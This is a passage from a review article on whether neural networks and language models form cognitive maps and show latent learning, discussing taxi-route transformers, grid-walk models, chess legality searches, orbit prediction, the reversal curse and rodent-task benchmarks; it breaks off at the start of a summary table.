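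The edit also disrupted the model's answer about whether Beth was Carol's mother, even though the correct answer is the same in both prompts. Positions explain this, because Beth is at +1 in the second prompt and the edit puts Carol at −2, which makes Beth three generations above her instead of one. Carol's states might instead have carried a copy of the first prompt's link between Alice and Beth, but that would not easily explain the disrupted answer.

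Qin and colleagues think both kinds of information may be present. In the large Llama model, the hidden states at the second "daughter" depended on both relations in the prompt, while those at "Carol" depended mainly on the most recent relation. The researchers don't know what makes a model rely on one kind of information rather than the other. They also saw occasional signs of positions in ordering tasks, but these are hard to interpret because the models often failed to answer "Unknown" when the prompt didn't determine the order.

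### Whether a graph of links is a map

A graph of links fits the broad definition of a cognitive map because it can guide new inferences. For example, the model can work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, although the prompt never states it. The graph also meets the three conditions that Millière and Buckner take from philosophical theories of representation: it carries information about the family, it affects the answers in the appropriate way, and it can be wrong, as the false memory shows.

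But people usually expect a map to show distances and directions as well as connections. A diagram of an underground railway shows which stations are connected, so a passenger can use it to plan a journey they have never made. It doesn't help someone walk from one station to another across a park, because it leaves out true distances and directions. The mice that ran straight from one food site to another needed that information, and according to O'Keefe and Nadel's theory, place cells provide a framework for it. A family tree contains no such spatial information, so a model loses little by storing it as links.

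The geography that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded is a different case because the models learned it throughout training, not from two sentences in a prompt. A model could have something like coordinates for Paris and Dakar and still store the relation between a newly described library and museum as a link. So far, the evidence for coordinates comes mostly from probes. The evidence for links is stronger because it comes from interventions.

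The evidence also comes from very small graphs. A graph of links is much wider than a strip map if it contains several routes the model can choose among. With three people and two links, there is only one route from Alice to Carol, so these experiments can't show whether a model would find another route if someone removed a link.

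## Models trained on routes, tested with detours and new grids

A city allows a test much closer to Tolman's than a family of three does, because it offers many routes between two points. Researchers train a network on journeys, then force it off its route or give it a new grid, and see whether it still finds its way. If it fails, it may have no map, a map that leaves out something the new task requires, or a good map that it doesn't use.

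### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns, written as compass directions such as N or SW.

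One model learned from the shortest route between each pair of points. Another learned from "noisy" shortest routes, computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate the effects of traffic. A third learned from random walks through the city.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their most probable next turns were legal, and linear probes could identify the taxi's current intersection from the hidden states more than 90 per cent of the time. For pairs of points that were not in the training data, 96 to 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs. A strip map holding one learned route could not have done this. But the shortest-path model had trained on 2.9 million routes, and there are only about 21 million possible pairs, so most new routes probably overlapped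 with many familiar ones.

### Two tests of coherence

Vafa and colleagues didn't trust the figure for legal turns, because a program can score well on it with almost no information. Their example is a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always rates the seven columns as equally likely, and keeps no record of the position, still offers a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

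Vafa and colleagues' own tests use longer continuations. For example, suppose a taxi starts at corner 1 of a street with five corners, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The directions "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to corner 2. The same moves are legal from there however the taxi arrived, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. They call this property sequence compression.

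The directions "right" and "right, right" lead to different corners, 2 and 3. The taxi can go left or right from either corner, so a test of single turns can't show whether the model distinguishes them. But "right, right, right" is possible from corner 2 and impossible from corner 3, because the street ends before the third move. The test of sequence distinction checks whether the model allows this sequence from corner 2 but not from corner 3, as a coherent model should.

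Distinction is scored by recall and precision. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats as distinguishing that truly are distinguishing. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent.

| Training routes | Position read by probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
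|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on all three coherence measures. The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same place differently about half the time.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. Large language models also had trouble. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fixed the answer, but it scored only 0.21 for compression when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

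### Flyovers and detours

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the models' maps. They had each model generate routes for 6,400 pairs of points and traced the routes with an algorithm that added a false street only when no real one fitted. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to cross the real streets on flyovers. To see whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers mislabelled random turns in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

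The detour test replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving it enough moves to reach the destination. Every street stayed open, so the model's task was to recover from these forced turns. The table shows the share of valid journeys.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
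| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Detours hardly affected the random-walk model until the researchers replaced most of its turns. Even when they replaced three quarters of them with whichever legal turn the model rated least likely, 51 per cent of its journeys were valid. MIT's news account of the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, therefore overstates the result when it reports that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail".

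Vafa suggests in the same account that random data expose a model to the full range of possible moves, including bad ones an expert would avoid. The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model and had 39 times as much training text. But the noisy-path model, which was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, handled detours no better than the shortest-path model. Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity, which fits Tolman's suggestion that too much repetition of one path produces a narrow map.

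Further training on shortest paths doesn't seem to help much. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 30 passes through the shortest-path data. With detours on 1 per cent of turns, it still produced valid journeys only 69 per cent of the time. Training it to predict several turns ahead, with extra constraints on its hidden states, raised this to 73 per cent.

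More training on random walks seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on those data for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With detours on three quarters of its turns, their ordinary transformer produced valid journeys 85 per cent of the time, and it scored 0.65 for compression. A model also trained to predict its own next hidden state reached 95 per cent and 0.71.

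### Losing track of position on a good map

The routes a model produces depend on both its map and how well it tracks the taxi's position. A driver with a perfect map who is wrong about which corner he has reached may make several turns that look absurd on the map. Random mislabelling doesn't reproduce errors of this kind.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, researchers examined the hidden states of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model and found that this was mostly what had gone wrong. They averaged the states from many visits to each intersection, then located the taxi on new rides by finding the nearest average. This method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

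They also tested whether the model uses this information. Suppose the taxi is just west of its destination and should go east. The researchers subtracted the vector for that intersection from the hidden state and added the vector for one just south of the destination. If the model uses the position, it should now go north. In 200 such tests, the model made the right move for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers used vectors for random intersections.

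A street map also has to show how intersections connect, so another set of probes was trained to predict where each legal turn would lead. These probes were right 89 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training.

The model also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, the model apparently still knew the streets, since more than 99 per cent of its turns were legal, but it completed only 23 per cent of the longest journeys, down from 94 per cent.

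The illegal turns happen because the model has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into hidden states of 1,600 numbers, so the intersections' vectors overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the vector for another intersection can become stronger, and the model then favours turns that are legal there. This mix-up is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* treated a similar tendency in Othello models as a sign that they lacked a full world model, but the taxi model has this tendency as well as a good map, and the tendency limits the damage from errors.

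The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never happens in training. Such positions made up only 5 per cent of all positions in the test rides, but 57 per cent of the rides that left the street map left it at one of them.

These findings also cast doubt on the compression test. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. If a model had a 98 per cent chance of passing at each turn, a continuation of 30 turns would pass only 55 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the destination farther away and left the two routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

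Strengthening the signal for the true position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The success rate in the researchers' version of the test with least-likely turns rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports their explanation, but many failures remained, either because the repair was crude or because something else is also wrong.

Vafa and colleagues' verdict holds up better for the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths. For these, the researchers could read the position with 90 per cent accuracy at only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, respectively. The earlier figures of 91 and 92 per cent were averages over whole rides, so they could be high even if many rarely visited intersections were hard to read. The two teams also used different methods. Probes for where the streets lead were right less than a quarter of the time. Yet both models had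 a working goal compass, so they seem to have a partial map that represents direction fairly well but the streets poorly.

### Random walks and shortest paths on small grids

The taxi models learned one city throughout their training. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 on a million four-by-four grids of places. Every grid had new two-letter names for its places, so a model couldn't memorise a map and had to work out each layout from the text it was given.

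One model learned to predict each step of 120-step random walks, written in a format such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". It then predicted next steps with 98.3 per cent accuracy on five-by-five grids, which were larger than any it had trained on. It could also complete a tour that visited every place and returned to the start.

The model's accuracy depended on how much of the walk it had seen. After two or three steps it was always right, and it strongly favoured reversing its last move, which is always legal. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps but was above 96 per cent beyond 30. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model relied on reversing at first and switched to a map once it had enough information to build one.

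The hidden states support this. By layer 8 of 12, linear probes predicted a place's coordinates from them with an R² of about 0.93. In the last two layers, the states for places with the same legal moves clustered together, much as those for intersections did in the taxi model.

To find out at which layer the model stopped needing the direction words, the researchers used walks that formed loops, where the last step returned to a place the model had already seen. They set the hidden states of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer and checked whether the model could still complete the loop. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100 per cent at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the model must have copied whatever it needed from the direction words into other hidden states, probably those of the places. For a simple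 step out and back, it no longer needed the words by layer 2.

Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, suspect that ordinary transformers lack the built-in structure needed to add up moves and so recognise that "up, right, right, down" leads to the same place as "right, right". They designed a new kind of transformer with that structure. Baumgartner and colleagues' model seems to have learned something similar without the new design, at least on small grids.

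Their other models had to find routes. One read a walk that visited each of the 16 places once, then had to give the shortest path between two of them. It did this perfectly, but on a five-by-five grid it found only 3.6 per cent of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. A copy trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps found 78 per cent. When the researchers removed the direction words from these two models, accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer. Both models seem to have kept using the directions through all their layers, much like an animal that relies on path integration.

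The 98.3 per cent figure is accuracy on single steps and the 3.6 per cent figure is accuracy on whole routes, so they can't be compared directly. Crossing a five-by-five grid also takes four moves in the same direction, while no straight line in the training grids was longer than three.

The models also received different amounts of training feedback. The random-walk model received a loss on every step, but the route-finding models received one only on their answers, which averaged about four places in length. Counting repeated passes through the data, the loss covered roughly 240 million steps for the random-walk model and 48 million for the first route-finding model. The route-finding models were never trained to predict the layout itself.

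The two route-finding models make a fairer comparison because they had the same task. Random walks clearly helped the second model on larger grids, although it also had 20 more passes of training. But its hidden states didn't form a clean grid, so exploration improved its behaviour without giving it the kind of map the random-walk model had.

### Searching for illegal chess moves

Random detours may miss a model's worst errors. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched 24 chess models for such errors. They call a model sound if it never responds to a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one, so a single counterexample proves it unsound. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest sets of games chose legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time.

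In the most effective search, a program played White against the model. On each turn it tried every legal move, checked how much probability the model would then give to illegal replies, and played the move that made an illegal reply most likely. The games started from 1,000 openings, each consisting of ten moves from the model's training data.

None of the models was sound. The search forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-token prediction. It did so in about 39 per cent of games against a model trained the same way on 16 million human games.

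This looks like the opposite of the taxi result, where random data produced the more robust model, possibly because the model trained on human games gives most of its probability to a few good moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that these moves keep the game close to familiar positions. When they began with 20 random moves, the search succeeded in 67 per cent of games, and after 60 random moves it succeeded in 86 per cent.

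Many of the models also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so at least part of what these models learned depended on the length of the sequence.

Linear probes could read the board from the chess models' hidden states, so Balogh and Jelasity asked whether errors on that board caused the illegal moves. They had White choose the move that caused the most errors in the decoded board. If the model used that board to choose its replies, this should have produced many illegal moves, but it usually produced fewer than random play by White did. When this method forced an illegal move from the model trained on human games, the move would have been legal on the decoded board only 19 per cent of the time. Usually the decoded board was more accurate than the model's reply suggested, and the reply was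 illegal on that board too.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of the models. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they probed only the last layer. Othello-GPT uses its board in the middle layers, yet changing the board in its last two layers has no effect. A chess model might likewise use its board earlier and still hold a decodable copy in the last layer. Testing this would require editing the board in the middle layers during the games that the search wins.

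### Orbits without Newton

Another way to test a model is to give it a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and three colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived them from a force:

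F ∝ m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Newton's laws apply to many problems besides orbits, so the researchers asked whether the model could apply them to those problems too.

They trained it further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces in 10,000 other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Different samples of systems gave different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. A learner given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the right law.

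That learner had an important advantage over the transformer, which saw only positions. Positions may not have been enough to work out the masses that the formula needs, because a planet's own mass cancels out of the equation for its motion, so a light planet and a heavier one can follow the same orbit. This is a less likely explanation for the transformer's failure in our own solar system, where it had seen some of the true forces.

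The researchers also ran a simpler test on a row of up to five positions, like the corners in the taxi example. They gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences that ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves along the row scored 0.48, and one without this earlier training scored 0.27. The earlier training helped with a new task, as exploration helped Haney's rats, although it left the transformer slightly worse at telling different positions apart. In Othello, earlier training gave the transformer no advantage on the same test.

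Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit model's failure partly to how positions were encoded in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model that represents distance this roughly will struggle to compute a force that depends on distance.

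Liu and colleagues trained their own models on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to make the models less sensitive to their own errors. They then varied how many past positions each model could use.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They describe the first model as Newtonian and the second as Keplerian. But the first model could hardly have avoided encoding the force. For short time steps,

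next position − 2 × present position + previous position ≈ acceleration × (time step)²

so a model that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has almost computed the acceleration already. For a planet of fixed mass, force is proportional to acceleration. The probe may therefore have read little more than the answer to the prediction task, in which case Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wouldn't call the world model emergent. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the encoded force would change the predicted orbit.

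The Keplerian model is more relevant to the original failure. It predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, so training a model only to predict positions would not favor Newton's account. A model could therefore fail the force test and still represent orbits well for the predictions it was trained to make. It is unknown whether the original model did, because Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses only in their own models.

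## Tests of latent learning in language models

The orbit model learned to predict positions and then had to predict forces, which it had not done before. Tolman's rats faced a similar change when food appeared at the end of a familiar maze. But latent learning is harder to identify in a network, because a network gets feedback throughout its training.

Tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves, so it was useful to Othello-GPT from the start. In this respect, Othello-GPT is more like the rats that found food every day than the rats that ran to an empty box. Reading a board from Othello-GPT's hidden states therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything without reinforcement.

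### Whether prediction error counts as reinforcement

A common rule for training a program by reward is

change in parameters ∝ R · ∇ log p(action)

Here R is the total reward that followed the action, and ∇ log p(action) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. Next-token training follows a very similar rule:

change in parameters ∝ ∇ log p(next token in the text)

This is the first rule with R fixed at 1 and the action taken from the text. A stimulus–response theorist could fairly say that training on "Plato taught Aristotle" strengthens the response "Aristotle" to the stimulus "Plato taught".

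Prediction error can, however, be seen as closer to what a rat gets from exploring than to food. A rat can learn from food that an outcome was good, but a model can learn from the next token only what came next. A rat in a maze without food also gets information about what comes next, and it can learn from this if it has a successor representation.

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent called MERLIN. One part of MERLIN learns to predict what the agent will sense and stores the results in memory. A separate part learns from reward which actions to choose.

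In one latent-learning test, an agent first collected apples in a T-maze that had a worthless object in a room at the end of each arm. It then collected apples in a long corridor. When it returned to the T-maze, the doors to the rooms were closed, and a glass box showed which of the two objects it now had to find. It had one chance to choose a room. An agent called MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while agents whose memories were shaped only by reward did no better than chance.

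MERLIN is good evidence that learning to predict can make an agent store information before it needs it. But MERLIN practised the whole sequence many times, and its predictor also learned to predict reward, so it isn't a pure case of learning without reward.

Prediction error therefore resembles both food and exploration in some ways, and deciding whether to call it a reward does little to settle whether the learning is latent. A more useful test is whether a network can apply what it has learned to a task it was not trained on.

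### Training on right and wrong answers alike

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate the rat experiments with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the unrewarded phase, a model wrote several answers to each mathematics problem and then trained on all of them with equal weight, right or wrong. In the rewarded phase, training favoured the correct answers. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for four of the six models.

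| Model | Before | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models show latent learning. All six models improved without reward, and all six scored higher at the end if they had started without it. But this final advantage was only 0.4 to 3.1 points, and most of the 3.1-point gain came from five extra correct answers on two short competition exams.

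The comparison with rats also has an important limit, because an exploring rat learns new things about the maze. These models saw only the problems and their own answers, with no sign of which answers were right, so they can only have become better at using what they already knew. The larger Llama model initially solved 23 per cent of a set of school problems, while the smaller one solved 46 per cent, so something other than mathematical ability was probably holding the larger model back, perhaps the way it presented its answers.

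Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that performance should improve without reward. The proof assumes that the answers a model has become more likely to give since the start of training tend to be the better ones, which is much of what they need to show.

### Who taught Aristotle?

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, give a definition that avoids the dispute about reinforcement. Let x be an experience, t a task, and f(x, t) the correct response. A model trains on

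[x, t, f(x, t)]

and then has to perform a different task, t′, that the same experience would answer. The model must already know how to do t′ in general, from other examples. It has never practised t′ on x.

In their example, x is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", t is "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?" They expect the following results:

| Question | Sentence is in the prompt | Sentence was only in training |
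|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The bottom right cell is the test of latent learning. The example stands for a fact that appears in only one direction in a model's training data, although commercial models can answer this particular question, presumably because many texts state the fact both ways. Berglund and colleagues named the failure to answer in the reverse direction the reversal curse.

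Lampinen and colleagues trained fairly small transformers from scratch on four kinds of task. They compared ordinary models with models that also had retrieval, which added relevant training documents or episodes to the context.

| Task | Practised in training | Latent test | Ordinary model | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Reciting codes, and encoding with some of their symbols | Encoding with the other symbols | Near zero | High |
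| Reversals | 20,000 facts and the reverses of 19,800 | The other 200 reverses | Near zero | High |
| Categories | Text about 1,100 entities | Reversals, two-step inferences and similar questions | Fairly good with associative hints, worse without | Somewhat better |
| Mazes | Finding 15 of 20 objects | Finding the other five | Low | Better, but far from perfect |

In the codebook test, the ordinary model could recite a code in full, including the symbols it had never used for encoding. It could also encode messages with those symbols when the code was in the prompt, but not when it had to rely on its memory of the code.

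The category task shows how a model can sometimes answer correctly without latent learning. If all birds have wings, a model that has never read that eagles have wings can still guess it from the association between eagles and birds. When Lampinen and colleagues used wrong answer options with similar associations, both kinds of model did worse.

### An agent that was never sated

The maze task comes closest to Tolman's experiments. An agent sees only the five-by-five patch of squares around it, and a cue indicates which object to find. On its way to a blue pyramid, the agent may pass a red sphere many times without ever having to look for the sphere in that maze. In the test, it has to find the red sphere.

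Retrieval helped both when the agent learned by reward in 3,072 mazes and when it learned to imitate the best routes in 100 smaller mazes. An ordinary agent also found some of the new objects, but it could find them just by wandering around.

Lampinen and colleagues regard the weak results of ordinary models as a gap between natural and artificial intelligence, and they compare their task to experiments in which rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. But their agent always had a goal during training, so it was more like a thirsty rat running past food, and rats often failed tests of that kind too. The gap may therefore be smaller than their comparison suggests.

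Retrieval was also much easier for the models than remembering is for an animal. The researchers used oracle retrieval, meaning they made sure the right experience was among those the model received, usually along with some irrelevant ones. In the imitation version of the mazes, every retrieved route was relevant and started at or near the agent's own location. These results show what a model can do once it has the right memory, but not how it would find that memory among millions.

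Retrieving only irrelevant documents didn't help with reversals, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. The models also needed practice in using their context. When no training document contained a fact together with its reverse, the retrieval model got only about 12 per cent of the latent reversals right. Without similar practice on codebooks, it got about 6 per cent.

Lampinen and colleagues liken retrieval to episodic memory (the memory of particular events), which depends on the hippocampus. In 1968 Kimble and Greene found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage. But Kimble and others later found some in rats with such damage, so the hippocampus is probably not necessary for every form of latent learning.

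### Why the prompt works better than the weights

If "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt, the hidden states for the whole sentence, including both names, are still available when the model processes a later question about Aristotle's teacher. The model's attention heads can then find the sentence and retrieve "Plato".

After training on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", a model keeps only a change in its weights. That change makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught". It also makes "Plato" more probable at the start of a sentence, but Aristotle hasn't been mentioned at that point, so the loss doesn't directly make "Plato" more probable as an answer to a question about Aristotle.

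Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). They gave models a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence. A model that reads "[blank] taught Aristotle" and must then predict "Plato" gets practice in the reverse direction. In another version, they never blanked out the name that came first in the sentence. The table shows how often models could reverse facts they had seen in only one direction.

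| Facts | Ordinary training | With blanks | First name never blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | Near 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the best evidence that prediction error works somewhat like reinforcement. On this task, the models learned little beyond the responses they had practised. They read the first name in every sentence, but they could give it as an answer only if training had made them predict it from the rest of the sentence.

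Even the successful models seem to have stored each fact twice, once in each direction. Their hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. Qin and colleagues found something similar for facts in the prompt, where a model used separate routes to get from a name to a role and from the role back to the name. The two directions could still be linked nonlinearly.

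The reversal curse may not be a permanent limit of next-token training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a form of regularization to the training data overcomes it, even in a one-layer transformer.

Another approach is to train the model on tasks it may face later. *Cortex* (2026) describes a method that generates questions about situations where a text might be useful, answers them with the text in context, and trains the model on the answers. This can make the knowledge easier to use, but it requires predicting which questions will come up, whereas retrieval happens after a question is asked.

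### A city worked out from its distances

Models can sometimes combine facts from many training documents to work out an answer that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five cities code names such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and known ones.

A city 16,900 kilometres from Sydney could be anywhere on a large circle. The distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and the distance from a third shows which is right. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer.

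After training on about 5,000 examples for each city, the model predicted distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. It also answered questions it had never practised, such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there, and was consistently right more often than a baseline that matched its answers to the wrong code names. The prompt contained no distances, and the model did not reason in writing before it answered.

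This result is compatible with the reversal curse, although the two seem to conflict. Identifying City 50337 as Paris helps to predict its distance from Sydney, so training favoured learning this, just as Othello-GPT's training favoured representing the board. Once the code name worked like "Paris" inside the model, the model could connect it to what it had already learned about French food. By contrast, being able to name Plato when asked who taught Aristotle does not help to predict the last word of "Plato taught Aristotle".

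The city experiment is therefore only partly an example of latent learning because, although the questions were new, the main thing the model had to learn was useful in training.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple associations may explain some successes of this kind. In one earlier experiment, a model was trained on separate statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. It then sometimes answered in German when asked to respond as Latent's AI. A chain of associations could lead from the company to the language, but it explains less naturally how a model inferred the city, since that required combining many noisy distances.

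Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable. In other tasks, GPT-3.5 learned the definitions of some functions from examples of their inputs and outputs but failed to learn others. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two.

GPT-3.5 also did worse with up to 200 examples in the prompt than after training. This reverses the prompt's usual advantage, though training used 5,000 examples and the model wasn't allowed to reason step by step. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) compares learning from the prompt with learning through training, using the same model and the same information. It finds that the prompt is better for recalling facts, while neither is consistently better for learning new tasks.

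### Maps described or explored in a prompt

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adapted navigation experiments on people into written puzzles. One describes a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with $50 in room 6. The model has to say which door to take. In later questions, the money has moved, a route is blocked or a new one has opened.

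The models tested included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude 1 and LLaMA-13B. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 for routes of one step and 0.55 for routes of three. It scored 0.56 on shortcuts and 0.55 on detours. In a more complicated network of rooms, it could list which rooms were connected but then invented connections or went in loops. When it had to find the shortest path to a neighbouring cluster of rooms, it failed all 30 times at the lowest randomness setting.

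Momennejad and colleagues concluded that these models had little or no ability to use cognitive maps, but some of the failures depended on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 1.00 on one kind of shortcut when it was also prompted to reason step by step. All these models are now long out of date. The puzzles tested whether a model could use a map it had just read, so they were not tests of latent learning.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, came closer to letting a model explore. They assigned ordinary words to the squares of a grid and wrote prompts listing the words visited on a long random walk through it. As the walk went on, the hidden states of open-weight Gemma and OLMo models came to reflect the grid's layout, with the states for neighbouring words closer together.

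The models then saw examples that paired each word with the one two squares below it, and had to complete another pair. At best they were right about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some were right more than 75 per cent of the time, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The models had formed something like a map during the walk but mostly couldn't use it for the new task.

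GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models solved the same task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Models evidently can't always use an experience just because it is in the prompt. "Plato taught Aristotle" states the needed fact directly, whereas a model has to piece the grid together from hundreds of steps. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

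### A benchmark of rodent tasks

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine standard laboratory tasks for rats and mice into text. They include a water maze, a T-maze, a maze with eight arms and a box with levers. Walls and objects appear as characters on a grid, and the model chooses whether to move forward, turn or stay. The instructions don't mention the goal, so the model has to discover it from rewards. Between turns, the model can keep a short note of what it has learned.

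Bugaud tested 13 models. The table shows the average success rates of some of them.

| Model or comparison | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rodents, approximate | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |

The largest improvement was in the eight-arm maze, where an animal must collect food from four arms without revisiting any. The best open-weight model succeeded 10 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 every time, compared with about 70 per cent for rodents. But when the task was to learn to escape to another compartment when a signal warned of punishment, most of the leading models succeeded in only 10 to 40 per cent of trials, while one open-weight model succeeded in 95 per cent.

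The comparison with rodents is only rough. Bugaud estimated the animals' success rates from published learning curves, and the leading models had ten trials per task in each of three views of the maze. The models' scores use whichever view worked best for each task. Using only the view from above lowers the scores by about 5 to 15 points, which could put even the best model below the rodents.

That view also shows the whole layout at once, and the water maze's hidden platform appears as a visible symbol. A model can therefore succeed without building a map from what it has seen along the way.

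None of the nine tasks tests latent learning, because rewards or punishments are present during training. An experimenter could test it by letting a model explore one of the mazes with the rewards switched off and only its immediate surroundings visible. After switching the rewards on, the experimenter could compare the model's first few trials with those of a model new to the maze, as Haney did with his rats.

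## What behaviour, decoding and intervention each show

Researchers have used five kinds of evidence to infer what a rat or a network has learned. Each supports a limited claim and leaves at least one simpler explanation open.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Rival it leaves standing | Test that would exclude the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
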